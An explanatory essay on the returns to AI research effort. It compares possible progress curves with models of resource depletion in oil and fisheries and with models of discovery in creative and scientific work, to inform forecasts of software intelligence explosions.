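# Does doubling AI research effort double AI progress? Comparing AI research with resource extraction and creative work

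## What it means for research effort and progress to double

AI systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, meaning designs and training methods that get more out of the same computing power. The returns function of AI research describes how much more the algorithms improve when developers devote more researchers, experiments or AI agents to them. One guess about this function is that doubling research effort doubles progress.

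Forecasters care how progress responds to effort because AI systems now do part of the research themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, with each machine building a cleverer successor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that an explosion need not follow if good ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits self-improvement.

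In the simplest models, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reviews, the size of an AI workforce equals the available computing power times the efficiency of the software. Doubling the efficiency therefore lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, and progress stays steady. If each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, it takes twice as long, and progress slows. If it takes less than twice the work, progress speeds up. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the same threshold as returns equal to one. With returns above one, automated research could lead to hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity within a finite time, while with returns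 below one, progress gradually slows even if investment continues.

### Efficiency, effort and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency, or A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers find a way to reach that level with half the computing power, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. By this measure, A doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or once every nine months. The measure is narrow because it leaves out everything that GPT-2 could not do.

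Research effort is the work that people and machines put into improving algorithms in a given period. It combines researchers, AI labour and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test research ideas. Cumulative effort, or E, is all the research effort spent on a problem up to a given date. If 100 researchers have worked on a problem for ten years, and we count only their labour, E is 1,000 researcher-years. Doubling E would take the same 100 people another ten years, or 200 people five years.

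An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If the side of a square grows by 1%, its area grows by about 2%, so the elasticity is two. For any formula of the form Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a. Doubling the input doubles the output if the elasticity is one, but raises it by only 41% if the elasticity is one half.

### Three claims in one sentence

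People who say that doubling effort doubles progress may have any of these in mind:

- The pace claim: twice as much effort this year produces twice as much progress this year.
- The cumulative claim: twice as much effort in total, since the work began, produces twice the algorithmic efficiency.
- The constant-growth claim: a research staff of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year.

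Suppose researchers in each of two fields put in exactly one unit of effort a year. In field P, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort. In field Q, every unit of effort doubles efficiency. These relationships sound alike, but they soon lead to different levels of efficiency.

| Year | Cumulative effort | Efficiency in P | Gain on previous year | Efficiency in Q | Gain on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
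| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% | 8 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 14% | 128 | 100% |

The cumulative claim is true in P, where going from four units of effort to eight raises efficiency from 4 to 8. The constant-growth claim is badly wrong there, because the yearly gain shrinks from 100% to 14%. In Q, the constant-growth claim is true, but the cumulative claim greatly understates the gain, since the same doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by sixteen.

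The table doesn't test the pace claim, because it covers only fields with a constant staff. Suppose both fields double their staff in year five. If the new people never get in the old people's way, P gains two units of efficiency instead of one, and Q goes through two doublings instead of one. In practice, two teams may well try the same idea at the same time. If twice the staff do only 1.4 times as much useful work, the pace claim fails in both fields, though every number in the table stays the same.

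This distinction matters for forecasts. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats a technological explosion as the probable result of automating research, but argues that the usual case for one is incomplete because forecasters also need to know how quickly technology improves our ability to use large amounts of effort at once. Duplication also complicates the cumulative claim. Ten people working for a century and a thousand people working for one year both spend 1,000 researcher-years, but nobody should expect the same results from them.

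Each claim sets a different elasticity equal to one. For the pace claim, it is the elasticity of this year's progress with respect to this year's effort. For the cumulative claim, it is the elasticity of A with respect to E. For the constant-growth claim, it is the elasticity of the yearly addition to A with respect to the current level of A, with effort held fixed. This last elasticity is one in field Q and zero in field P, where researchers add one unit a year whatever the level of A. Cunningham and colleagues build their basic model around it. With effort fixed, percentage growth in A slows as A rises if the elasticity is below one, stays constant if it is exactly one, and speeds up if it is above one.

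### Four candidate curves

Four formulas for the link between A and E cover most of what people have in mind:

- Linear: A = k × E, where k is a constant. Doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, as in field P.
- Power law: A = k × E^r. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which is 1.41 if r is one half and 4 if r is two. The exponent r is the return to research, and the linear curve is the special case where r equals one.
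- Logarithmic: A = a + b × log₂(E), where a and b are constants. Doubling cumulative effort adds the same amount b each time, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 gains no more than going from one to two.
- Levelling off at a ceiling: A = M × (1 − e^(−E/c)), where M is the highest efficiency possible and c sets how quickly researchers use up the room below it. At first the curve is almost straight. Later, extra effort brings next to nothing.

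Field Q fits none of them because its efficiency grows exponentially with cumulative effort. An exponential eventually outgrows any power law, however large r is.

The same growth in effort produces different rates of progress on these curves. Suppose cumulative effort doubles every year, going 1, 2, 4, 8. On the linear curve, efficiency also goes 1, 2, 4, 8, and on a power law with r of one half it grows by a steady 41% a year. On a logarithmic curve with both constants set to one, it goes 1, 2, 3, 4, so the yearly gains fall from 100% to 50% to 33%. In field Q, it goes 1, 2, 8, 128. Someone who knew only how fast effort was growing therefore could not say whether progress would hold steady, slow down or accelerate.

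Doubling effort multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every level of effort only on a power law, where the elasticity is constant. On the logarithmic curve just used, the elasticity falls from 0.36 after eight units of effort to 0.13 after 1,024. If efficiency has a ceiling, the elasticity falls towards zero. An accurate estimate of returns from one period may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

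It is hard to say how soon a ceiling would matter, partly because AI software has many components, some with more room to improve than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, while other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a ceiling for software as a whole, with returns that worsen as software approaches it. A ceiling can also apply to a single approach. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best system that could run on the same computing power, in which case a new kind of system would raise the limit.

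### Which curve counts as "no diminishing returns"?

The computer scientist Aaron Roth treated linear returns as the optimistic extreme in his blog post *Takeoff Speed* (2018), which works through a toy model of a self-improving AI. The AI does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence is a function of all the research done so far. Roth compared the linear case to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. In that case, intelligence grows exponentially. If intelligence rises only with the square root of accumulated research, it grows in a straight line over time. If it rises with the logarithm, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. Roth concluded that exponential growth requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which seemed unlikely to him.

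Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the post. Linear returns mean that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Christiano found it nearly as natural for each fixed amount of extra effort to double efficiency, as in field Q, and thought that in practice a clever trick more often improves efficiency by 10% than adds one fixed unit. Starting from an efficiency of 10, a hundred tricks that each add one unit raise it to 110, an elevenfold gain, while a hundred that each improve it by 10% multiply it by almost 14,000. Roth granted that multiplicative gains make linear returns more plausible, and had not thought of the point before.

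The argument shows that linear returns aren't the best case. It doesn't show that AI research has steeper returns, because it leaves out how much effort each trick takes to find. Suppose every trick adds 10% to efficiency and takes 10% more effort to find than the one before. Then efficiency grows roughly in proportion to total effort, so returns are roughly linear. If each trick takes 21% more effort than the last, efficiency grows with the square root of effort. "Linear returns" can therefore describe a field where ideas keep getting harder to find, but no faster than the gains compound. Christiano himself concluded that one has to look at the data.

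### Why the unit matters

This assumes that people agree on how to measure progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every year for five years, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Measured in multiples of the starting level, the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so progress seems to be accelerating. On a logarithmic scale that counts doublings, the same history is a straight line from zero to five. Now suppose that each doubling also halves a system's error rate on some benchmark, starting from 50%. Its scores are 50, 75, 87.5, 93.8, 96.9 and 98.4. The last year adds less than two points, so progress on the benchmark seems to have stalled.

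Chess programs have improved roughly linearly over the years in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Forethought points out that either description would be fair. Measures of reliability can differ even more. If a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its percentage of correct answers only rises to 100.

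Another commenter on *Takeoff Speed* doubted that the growth equations meant much without a defined scale for intelligence, because a quantity that grows exponentially has a logarithm that grows linearly. Someone else suggested plotting the AI's accumulated research instead of its intelligence. With square-root returns, linear growth in intelligence then appears as quadratic growth in research, but the point where growth turns exponential stays the same. So some conclusions survive a change of unit. A quantity that goes to infinity in a finite time still does so after taking its logarithm, though converting it to a percentage can hide this.

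Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this trouble because it can be measured in ratios of computing power, and halving the compute means the same thing whichever benchmark is used. Capability scales have no comparable natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities by about 6.5%, but they define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that puts many benchmarks on one scale. A different definition would change the 6.5% figure but not the strength of the whole feedback loop, because the response of research to capability would change to compensate.

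Efficiency also has a drawback as a measure of progress, because it doesn't measure ability directly. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might do poorly at work whose results can't be scored cleanly. If so, rapid growth in A would be little help in predicting how soon AI systems will master such work.

### Two comparisons

Comparing research with other kinds of work can at least suggest why it would follow one curve and not another, which no formula explains by itself. In mining or oil drilling, people draw on a limited stock and tend to take the easiest deposits first, so later finds cost more. How much more depends on what is left in the ground. People apply the same idea to research when they talk about low-hanging fruit, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats it as the main force working against runaway progress.

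Most attempts by songwriters and other creative workers achieve little, and the few best matter most. More attempts will probably make the best one better, by an amount that depends on how widely attempts vary in quality. A hit can also make new kinds of work possible, as a new musical style does for later songs, so the supply of ideas worth trying may grow as people try them.

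## Resource extraction: returns from a stock that is used up

Extraction is the easier comparison to write as a formula. Suppose a region holds a fixed stock of oil, S, and each unit of exploration finds the same share of whatever is still in the ground. Call the total found so far F. What remains is S − F, and a little extra effort finds oil at the rate k × (S − F), where k measures how well people search. The remainder therefore shrinks by a constant percentage with every unit of effort, and after cumulative effort E the total found is:

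F = S × (1 − e^(−kE))

This is the levelling-off curve from the list of candidates, with S as its ceiling. If the stock is 100 and each unit of effort yields 10% of what remains, k is about 0.105. The first unit yields 10, the second yields 9 (10% of the remaining 90), and so on.

| Units of effort so far | Total found | Found by the next unit | Effect of doubling the effort so far |
|---|---|---|---|
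| 1 | 10 | 9 | × 1.9 |
| 5 | 41 | 5.9 | × 1.6 |
| 10 | 65 | 3.5 | × 1.3 |
| 20 | 88 | 1.2 | × 1.1 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 0.15 | × 1.01 |

Going from 5 units of effort to 10 multiplies the total extracted by about 1.6, while going from 20 to 40 multiplies it by only 1.1. Each barrel takes more effort as the stock shrinks, and after 20 units of effort, a barrel takes about eight times as much as the first ones did.

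Returns diminish here even if nobody drills the best spots first. Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues (1980), in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, explain this by imagining disks dropped at random on a patch of floor. The first disks land on bare floor and later ones increasingly overlap, so the covered area follows the formula above. Much the same happens with exploratory wells, because a dry well rules out any field centred close to it. In the Denver basin, an oil region in the western United States, the average well drilled by the end of 1952 had ruled out 0.545 square miles for fields of about one square mile. Two years later the average had fallen to 0.478, simply because the wells were more crowded.

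### Why the big fields come first

Oil fields also differ in size, which the formula ignores. In 1958 J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts published a model of exploration in the Denver basin that accounts for size. In their model, the chance that one exploratory well hits a given field is the field's area divided by the search area, times a constant for the efficiency of exploration. An efficiency of one means that drillers do no better than they would by drilling at random.

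Suppose drillers place wells at random over 10,000 square miles. Each well has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a given field of ten square miles, and a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a given field of one square mile. After 1,000 wells, the drillers will have found about 63% of the larger fields and 10% of the smaller ones. So even random drilling tends to find large fields early. *Exploration history and random drilling models* (1976) concludes that a random model can explain the main features of American exploration, including the steady rise in drilling cost per barrel.

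Real drillers use geology, which makes early returns better and later ones worse than in random drilling. Drew and colleagues give the example of 100 fields of equal size in 10,000 square miles. Random drilling finds ten fields in each thousand square miles searched. With an efficiency of 2.5, drillers find 23 fields in the first thousand and an average of 0.3 in the last. For the Denver basin, Drew and colleagues estimated an efficiency of two to four for larger fields and about one for small fields. Drillers would therefore find 84% of the fields of roughly two to four million barrels by the time they had searched half the area.

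Using only the record up to the end of 1954, the team's model also predicted fairly accurately how much oil the next 15,195 wells would find by 1969. This is good evidence that depletion follows a regular path once people have settled on where to look, though the basin was chosen partly for its simple geology.

In 1967, the geologist M. King Hubbert calculated how much oil explorers in the contiguous United States had found per foot of exploratory drilling, dividing the record into blocks of 100 million feet. The yield peaked at 276 barrels a foot in the third block, when explorers found the giant East Texas field. It then fell exponentially to about 35 barrels a foot by the end of 1966, after some 1.5 billion feet of drilling. The depletion law predicts an exponential fall because each unit of effort finds a fixed share of the remaining oil, which is itself shrinking exponentially. But the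 law also predicts that the yield is highest at the start, whereas the actual yield rose until the third block.

Some regions declined much more abruptly. *Atlas of Discovery Rate Profiles*, by Drew, Grender and Turner, covers 35 oil provinces. In one of them, the Chautauqua platform, fewer than 2,000 wildcats (exploratory wells in unproven ground) had found about 85% of the oil and gas by 1930. Another 11,500 wildcats over the next 45 years found only about one billion barrels, compared with more than seven billion from the early wells. People kept drilling because they still found small fields at a nearly constant rate, and many were worth having. Counting discoveries instead of barrels would therefore have made the decline look much smaller.

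### When the stock regrows

Fish differ from oil because the stock replaces itself. In the model that Schaefer (1967), in *Fishery dynamics and present status of the yellowfin tuna population*, applied to tuna in the eastern Pacific, the stock grows through natural regrowth and shrinks through fishing:

dP/dt = gP(L − P) − cXP

Here P is the weight of the fish stock, L is the largest stock the sea can support, and g sets how quickly the stock regrows. X is the number of days fished in a year and c is the catch rate, so the last term is the year's catch. The stock holds steady when the catch equals the regrowth, which gives P = L − (c/g)X. Each extra day of fishing lowers the steady stock by the same amount.

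Nobody can count the tuna directly, so Schaefer used the catch per day of fishing as a measure of how many were left. From records for 1934 to 1955, he estimated that the steady daily catch, in pounds, would be 11,246 minus the number of days fished per year divided by 6.104. At 17,200 days a year, the steady annual catch is about 145 million pounds. Doubling the effort to 34,300 days raises it by only a third, to a maximum of 193 million pounds. Doubling the effort again reduces it to about zero because the fleet has wiped out the stock. That last result shouldn't be taken literally, since it comes from extending a straight line beyond any level of fishing Schaefer had observed. The maximum is better supported, since a line fitted to data through 1965 was not significantly different.

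For oil, the basic law depends only on cumulative effort, but in a fishery timing also matters, because spreading out the effort gives the stock more time to recover. If a fleet spreads 34,300 days of fishing over two years, its steady catch is about 290 million pounds in total, compared with 193 million if it fishes all those days in one year.

Catch per unit of effort has fallen sharply in many places, for example by 91% in Mozambique and 88% in the Marshall Islands, according to figures collected in *Reconstructing the spatial and temporal dynamics of Ecuador’s artisanal small-scale fisheries*. But this measure can miss a decline in the stock if fishing gear improves. If a new trap catches twice as many lobsters from the same stock, and the stock then halves, the catch per trap stays the same. Something like this happened in Norway after fishers adopted two-chamber traps in the 1980s.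 *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* reports that the uncorrected catch rate looked stable in the following decades, while the rate adjusted for better traps fell substantially.

### Technology against depletion

Better methods can change the depletion curve in two ways. Some raise k, so that people find the same stock with less effort. In the example above, if one unit does the work of two, ten units of effort find 88 of the 100 instead of 65. The total that can be found stays the same, but people approach it sooner. Others raise S by opening up deposits that nobody could reach before. After 20 units of effort, the next unit finds only 1.2 in the old stock, but it would find 10 in a second, untouched stock of the same size.

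Discovery rates can rise sharply when explorers reach new rock layers. In the Gulf of Mexico, the yield rose from less than two million barrels of oil and gas per well to nearly eight million between the 3,000th and 3,500th wildcat, as explorers found major gas deposits in younger rocks.

Shale drilling enlarged the stock of recoverable oil in the United States. American oil production peaked at 10.2 million barrels a day in 1970 and then fell for about 35 years, close to the path Hubbert had predicted in the 1950s. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale and other dense rock that had yielded little, and production passed 10 million barrels a day again in November 2017. Shale wells run down much faster than conventional ones, so producers have to keep drilling. But a forecast based on the old stock left out most of the oil that was available.

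Over longer periods, technical progress has often outweighed depletion. The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) that the cost of extracting a unit of most natural resources in the United States had not risen between 1870 and 1957, with timber the main exception. For minerals it had fallen. They attributed much of this to technical progress. *Increasing resource scarcity* extended the cost series past 1957 and found that scarcity was still mostly decreasing by this measure. But *Measuring natural resource scarcity* evaluated Barnett and Morse's method, reconsidered resource prices up to 1973, and concluded that the evidence alone couldn't settle whether resources were becoming scarcer.

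A flat cost curve could mean that depletion and technological progress are both weak, or that both are strong and offset each other. The two cases are hard to tell apart because cumulative finds and technology both grow over time. The economist John Livernois concluded in 1988 that researchers could at best estimate the net effect of depletion and progress. In *Technological Change, Depletion and the U.S. Petroleum Industry* (1998), Cuddington and Moss tried to separate the two effects by counting technologies. They searched the trade literature and identified 205 techniques that came into widespread use between 1947 and 1990, such as three-dimensional seismic imaging.

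They found that technology had a large effect for natural gas. The average cost of finding new reserves rose by 2.3% a year between 1970 and 1989, after inflation. Their model implies that it would have risen by 22.1% a year, doubling about every three and a half years, if no new technology had come into use after 1973. For oil, the difference was small, and the estimated effect of technology was not statistically significant.

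The 22.1% figure assumes that companies would have kept finding as much gas as they actually did, whatever the cost, though they would probably have looked for less. It also depends on how new techniques enter the model. Cuddington and Moss got a clear result when each technique raised the productivity of existing methods by a fixed percentage, but not when it added another variety of method. They also count a minor improvement in drill bits the same as seismic imaging.

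Other studies of American oil disagree about whether technical change or depletion had the stronger effect. Fagan (1997), in *Resource Depletion and Technical Change*, used data from 27 large producers between 1977 and 1994. By the end of that period, technical change was cutting finding costs by 15% a year onshore and 18% offshore, while depletion raised them by an average of 7% and 12%. *Exploration and Development of U.S. Oil and Gas Fields, 1955-2002* looked at the number of wells drilled in each state instead of finding costs, and found that scarcity dominated. I don't expect one number to reconcile these results, since they cover different years and measure different things. Extraction has no single returns curve, because the same doubling of effort can bring much less oil than before, or more, depending on how technique has changed.

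### Asteroids, mammals and elements

In a few areas of science, people search for a limited set of things. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) examines minor planets (mostly asteroids), mammal species and chemical elements. Larger asteroids and mammals are easier to find, so the paper measures ease of discovery by the average size of those discovered each year. Heavy elements tend to be rare and unstable, so for elements it uses the inverse of atomic weight.

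| Discoveries | Period | Yearly decline in ease | Time for ease to halve | Share of variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | 0.7% | 93 years | 35% |

An exponential decline fits the data for asteroids very well and the data for mammals and elements loosely. Even so, zoologists described about 250 new mammal species a decade and chemists found about four elements a decade, both at a fairly steady pace, while the number of known asteroids grew almost exponentially. Arbesman treats the rate of discovery as effort multiplied by ease, so rising effort can make up for falling ease for a long time, but not forever if the set of things to find is small. Anatomists, for example, found the last major internal organ in the human body, the parathyroid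 gland, in 1880.

Arbesman tracked how ease of discovery changed over time and had no direct data on how much work went into each field, so these figures don't measure the returns to effort. Size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A small asteroid that was invisible in 1850 may be easy to find with a modern telescope. And since most mammals are small, later finds would tend to be small once zoologists had described the conspicuous large ones, however much effort the later finds took.

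*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) compares this kind of science to collecting a set of coupons. If there are 100 equally common coupons, 100 random draws produce about 63 different ones, and the next 100 add only about 23, which follows the same depletion law. New instruments can add coupons to the set, just as better telescopes make more minor planets detectable.

### AI research as extraction

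If AI research worked this way, there would be a limited set of possible improvements to algorithms. Researchers would tend to find the largest ones early, later ones would be smaller or harder to find, and efficiency would level off at a ceiling. More researchers or AI agents would reach that ceiling sooner but would not raise it. Only a new kind of system, with its own untouched stock of improvements, could raise the ceiling.

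This would not rule out a long period of accelerating progress, because algorithmic improvements multiply, whereas barrels of oil add up. Suppose all possible improvements amount to 20 doublings of efficiency, roughly a millionfold gain, and each unit of effort finds 10% of the doublings that remain. Increasing effort from 5 units to 10 then adds 4.8 doublings, and increasing it from 10 to 20 adds 4.5. The step from 20 to 40 adds 2.1, still well above the threshold of one at which automated research could speed itself up. The step from 40 to 80 is the first to fall below that threshold, adding 0.3, but researchers have already found 98.5% of the stock by the time they reach 40 units.

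Such a period can happen only if the stock is large enough. Under this law, doubling cumulative effort uncovers at most a quarter of the original stock. So if the possible improvements amount to fewer than four doublings, returns stay below one from the beginning.

It would be hard to tell from early data which case applies. If each unit of effort finds 10% of what remains of a stock of 100, the first two units find 19. If each finds 1% of what remains of a stock of 1,000, they find 19.9. After ten units the totals are 65 and 96, but by then the smaller stock is mostly gone. Oil forecasters had the same difficulty. *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1*, in Oil & Gas Journal, points out that Hubbert's method of estimating the ceiling from past discoveries works only after yearly discoveries have clearly passed their peak.

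## Creative work: returns from many attempts

The number of hit songs depends on how many songs people write and how often a song succeeds. Songs don't run out the way oil fields do, since each oil discovery leaves one fewer field to find.

### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that artists and scientists tend to produce their masterpieces in the same periods as most of their forgettable work. The ratio of major works to total output fluctuated at random over a career and showed no trend with age. Psychologists call this the equal-odds rule. If a share h of someone's works succeed, then:

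expected successes = h × attempts

Doubling the attempts doubles the expected successes. Sarnecka Lab (2017) explains that this rule applies across people as well as across the years of one career, so prolific and unproductive scientists should succeed in about the same share of their attempts.

Luck alone will make their records differ somewhat. If each work has a 10% chance of success, people who each produce 100 works will average ten successes, and about three-quarters of them will have between seven and thirteen. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues test the rule by comparing the scatter in real records with what luck would produce. More scatter suggests that people have different success rates, while significantly less is strong evidence against the rule.

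The best evidence on scientists comes from *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016). The team reconstructed thousands of careers in seven disciplines and counted the citations each paper had received after ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but only because that is when they publish most. The same pattern appeared when the team shuffled the order of each scientist's papers.

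These results support the rule within a career but not between people. If every paper had the same chance of success, scientists with similar output would have similar records, but their records differ greatly. Sinatra and colleagues therefore give each scientist a fixed multiplier, Q. In their model, a paper's impact is Q times the project's potential, which is drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone.

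Sinatra and colleagues estimate that a project one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times the citations, and that a scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times the citations on every paper. With the same Q, writing 100 papers instead of 50 raises the citations of a scientist's best paper by only about 28%. They conclude that higher output alone does little to raise a scientist's chance of a very high-impact paper.

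This applies to individuals, but a whole field may respond differently. If every scientist wrote twice as many papers, readers would not have twice as much time to read and cite them.

### The total and the best

The 28% figure is much smaller than the doubling under the equal-odds rule because the rule is about how many works meet a fixed standard, while the 28% figure is about the best attempt. For many purposes, people use only the best attempt. For example, when people want the fastest method of sorting a list, a new method matters only if it is faster than every existing one.

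Suppose attempts are independent draws from one continuous distribution, which can have any shape. After 99 draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in 100, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) shows that the expected number of records in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The sum is 5.19 for 100 draws and 5.88 for 200, so the second hundred attempts produce only 0.69 new records on average.

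The distribution does determine how much each record improves on the last. If the tail is exponential with mean one, so that the chance of a draw exceeding x is e^(−x), a new record beats the old one by one unit on average, however high the old one was. The expected best therefore equals the expected number of records, and it rises from 5.19 to 5.88.

With a Pareto tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−α), so a smaller α makes extreme successes more likely. If α is 2, a new record is on average twice as good as the old one, however high the old one was, and the expected best grows with the square root of the number of draws.

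| How attempts vary | Best of 100 | Best of 200 | Gain | Gain from 10,000 to 20,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Exponential tail, mean 1 | 5.19 | 5.88 | 13% | 7% |
| Pareto tail, α = 2 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 41% | 41% |

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general result that covers all three rows. As the number of draws K grows, the best draw Z rises just fast enough to keep K × (the chance that a single draw beats Z) stable. For the exponential tail, this product is K × e^(−Z), so Z grows as log K. For the Pareto tail, it is K × Z^(−α), so Z grows as K^(1/α).

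So trial and error can produce three of the candidate curves. If quality has a maximum, the quality of the best attempt levels off as attempts accumulate. If quality has an exponential tail, the curve is logarithmic. If it has a Pareto tail, the curve is a power law, with returns r equal to 1/α. For r to exceed one, α must be below one, which makes extreme successes so common that the mean quality is infinite.

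### Kortum's model of research

The economist Samuel Kortum used this mathematics to explain why patenting and productivity growth in American industry had not risen over several decades, even though the number of researchers had risen sharply. American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) models researchers as drawing new production techniques at random. A technique earns a patent only if it beats the best one so far, so a smaller share of draws succeed as research accumulates. If the research stock grows by a steady percentage each year, the growing number of draws exactly offsets the falling success rate, and the number of patents each year stays constant.

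Steady productivity growth also requires assuming that the draws have a Pareto tail. Each patent then improves productivity by the same percentage on average. Productivity's growth rate is the research stock's growth rate divided by α, so if the stock grows by 4% a year and α is two, productivity grows by 2% a year. With a fixed research staff, the stock grows by an ever smaller percentage, so productivity growth in this model fades towards zero, contrary to the constant-growth claim.

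In Kortum's model, ideas get harder to find even though they never run out. The distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, and later researchers succeed less often only because they have a higher record to beat. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence that a field is using up a limited stock of ideas.

The estimates available to Kortum suggested low returns to research. Econometric studies generally put the elasticity of productivity with respect to the research stock below 0.1, so doubling all past research would raise productivity by at most 7%. At those values, industrial research explains only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. When Kortum instead chose parameters to match the actual growth of research and productivity, the model predicted that companies would spend more on research than they actually did.

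The economist Tom Cunningham points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if search were random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In practice, people direct their search, and earlier discoveries give them better things to try.

### Recombination

A discovery can also become part of later ones. With 10 discoveries there are 45 possible pairs, and with 20 there are 190. If a combination can include any number of discoveries, 10 allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow more than a million, because each new discovery doubles the count.

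*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed new varieties, then crosses those too. The number of possible ideas soon far exceeds what anyone can examine. Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends less on having new ideas than on turning the many possible ones into something usable.

Charles Jones combined this idea with Kortum's model. Suppose researchers know the quality of every recipe they can make from N ingredients, which amounts to 2^N draws. With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. The logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so combination turns the logarithmic curve into a straight line.

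| Tail of the distribution | Best of K separate attempts grows as | Best recipe from N ingredients grows as | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(log K) | √N | × 1.41 |
| Exponential | log K | N | × 2 |
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | 2^(N/α) | grows with N |

In the Pareto case, every new ingredient multiplies the quality of the best recipe by the same factor, as in field Q. If researchers added ingredients at a growing rate, quality would grow faster than exponentially. But Jones's model doesn't require a Pareto tail for exponential growth, because ordinary thin-tailed distributions are enough if the number of ingredients grows exponentially.

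The weak point is the work needed to evaluate the recipes. Once researchers have evaluated every recipe from 20 ingredients, a 21st gives them another million to evaluate. If each recipe takes the same effort, total effort doubles with every ingredient, but the best recipe improves by only a fixed amount when recipe quality has an exponential tail. The quality of the best recipe therefore again grows with the logarithm of effort.

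Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations immediately. The economist George Akerlof is said to have compared such combinations to chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters likewise find good moves without examining every line of play. Jones's reply seems right for obviously bad combinations, but it assumes that people can still pick out the good ones as the number of plausible combinations grows.

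Jones also tests the two models against patents. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of new patents, while Jones's implies a growing one. In Jones's model, improvements from a thin tail are small, so growth requires more and more of them. By 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to American inventors. In Kortum's model, an increase on that scale would have raised economic growth about eightfold, which didn't happen.

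Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise in patenting. But patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, mostly before the legal changes had much effect. "Breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, increased more than twentyfold over a century. However, their number was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, so the evidence favours Jones but is not conclusive.

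Recombination is easier to observe directly in drugs because chemists can list the parts of each molecule. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% introduced a new group, a share that had been falling.

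In Teng's model of the industry, growth without recombination would be 80% lower in the short run and zero in the long run. The long-run result depends on the assumption that firms looking for new ingredients increasingly find ones that others have already discovered. The drug data show that a field can keep producing new combinations while new ingredients become scarce, but they don't show how much extra effort each combination took.

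### Recorded music and live performance

Digital technology made music cheaper to record and distribute, and the number of new releases roughly tripled between 2000 and 2008. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel studied the effect of these additional attempts in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018). If record companies could predict success, they would already have released the best songs, and the additional ones would all have been poor. Because companies predict badly, some of the additional releases became popular, and listeners gained much more from them than they would have if companies had known what would sell.

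Oil drillers can predict success better than creative workers can. They drill the most promising sites first, so later wells do worse. This suggests that the better people are at ranking ideas in advance, the less they should expect from extra effort on the ideas they have not yet tried.
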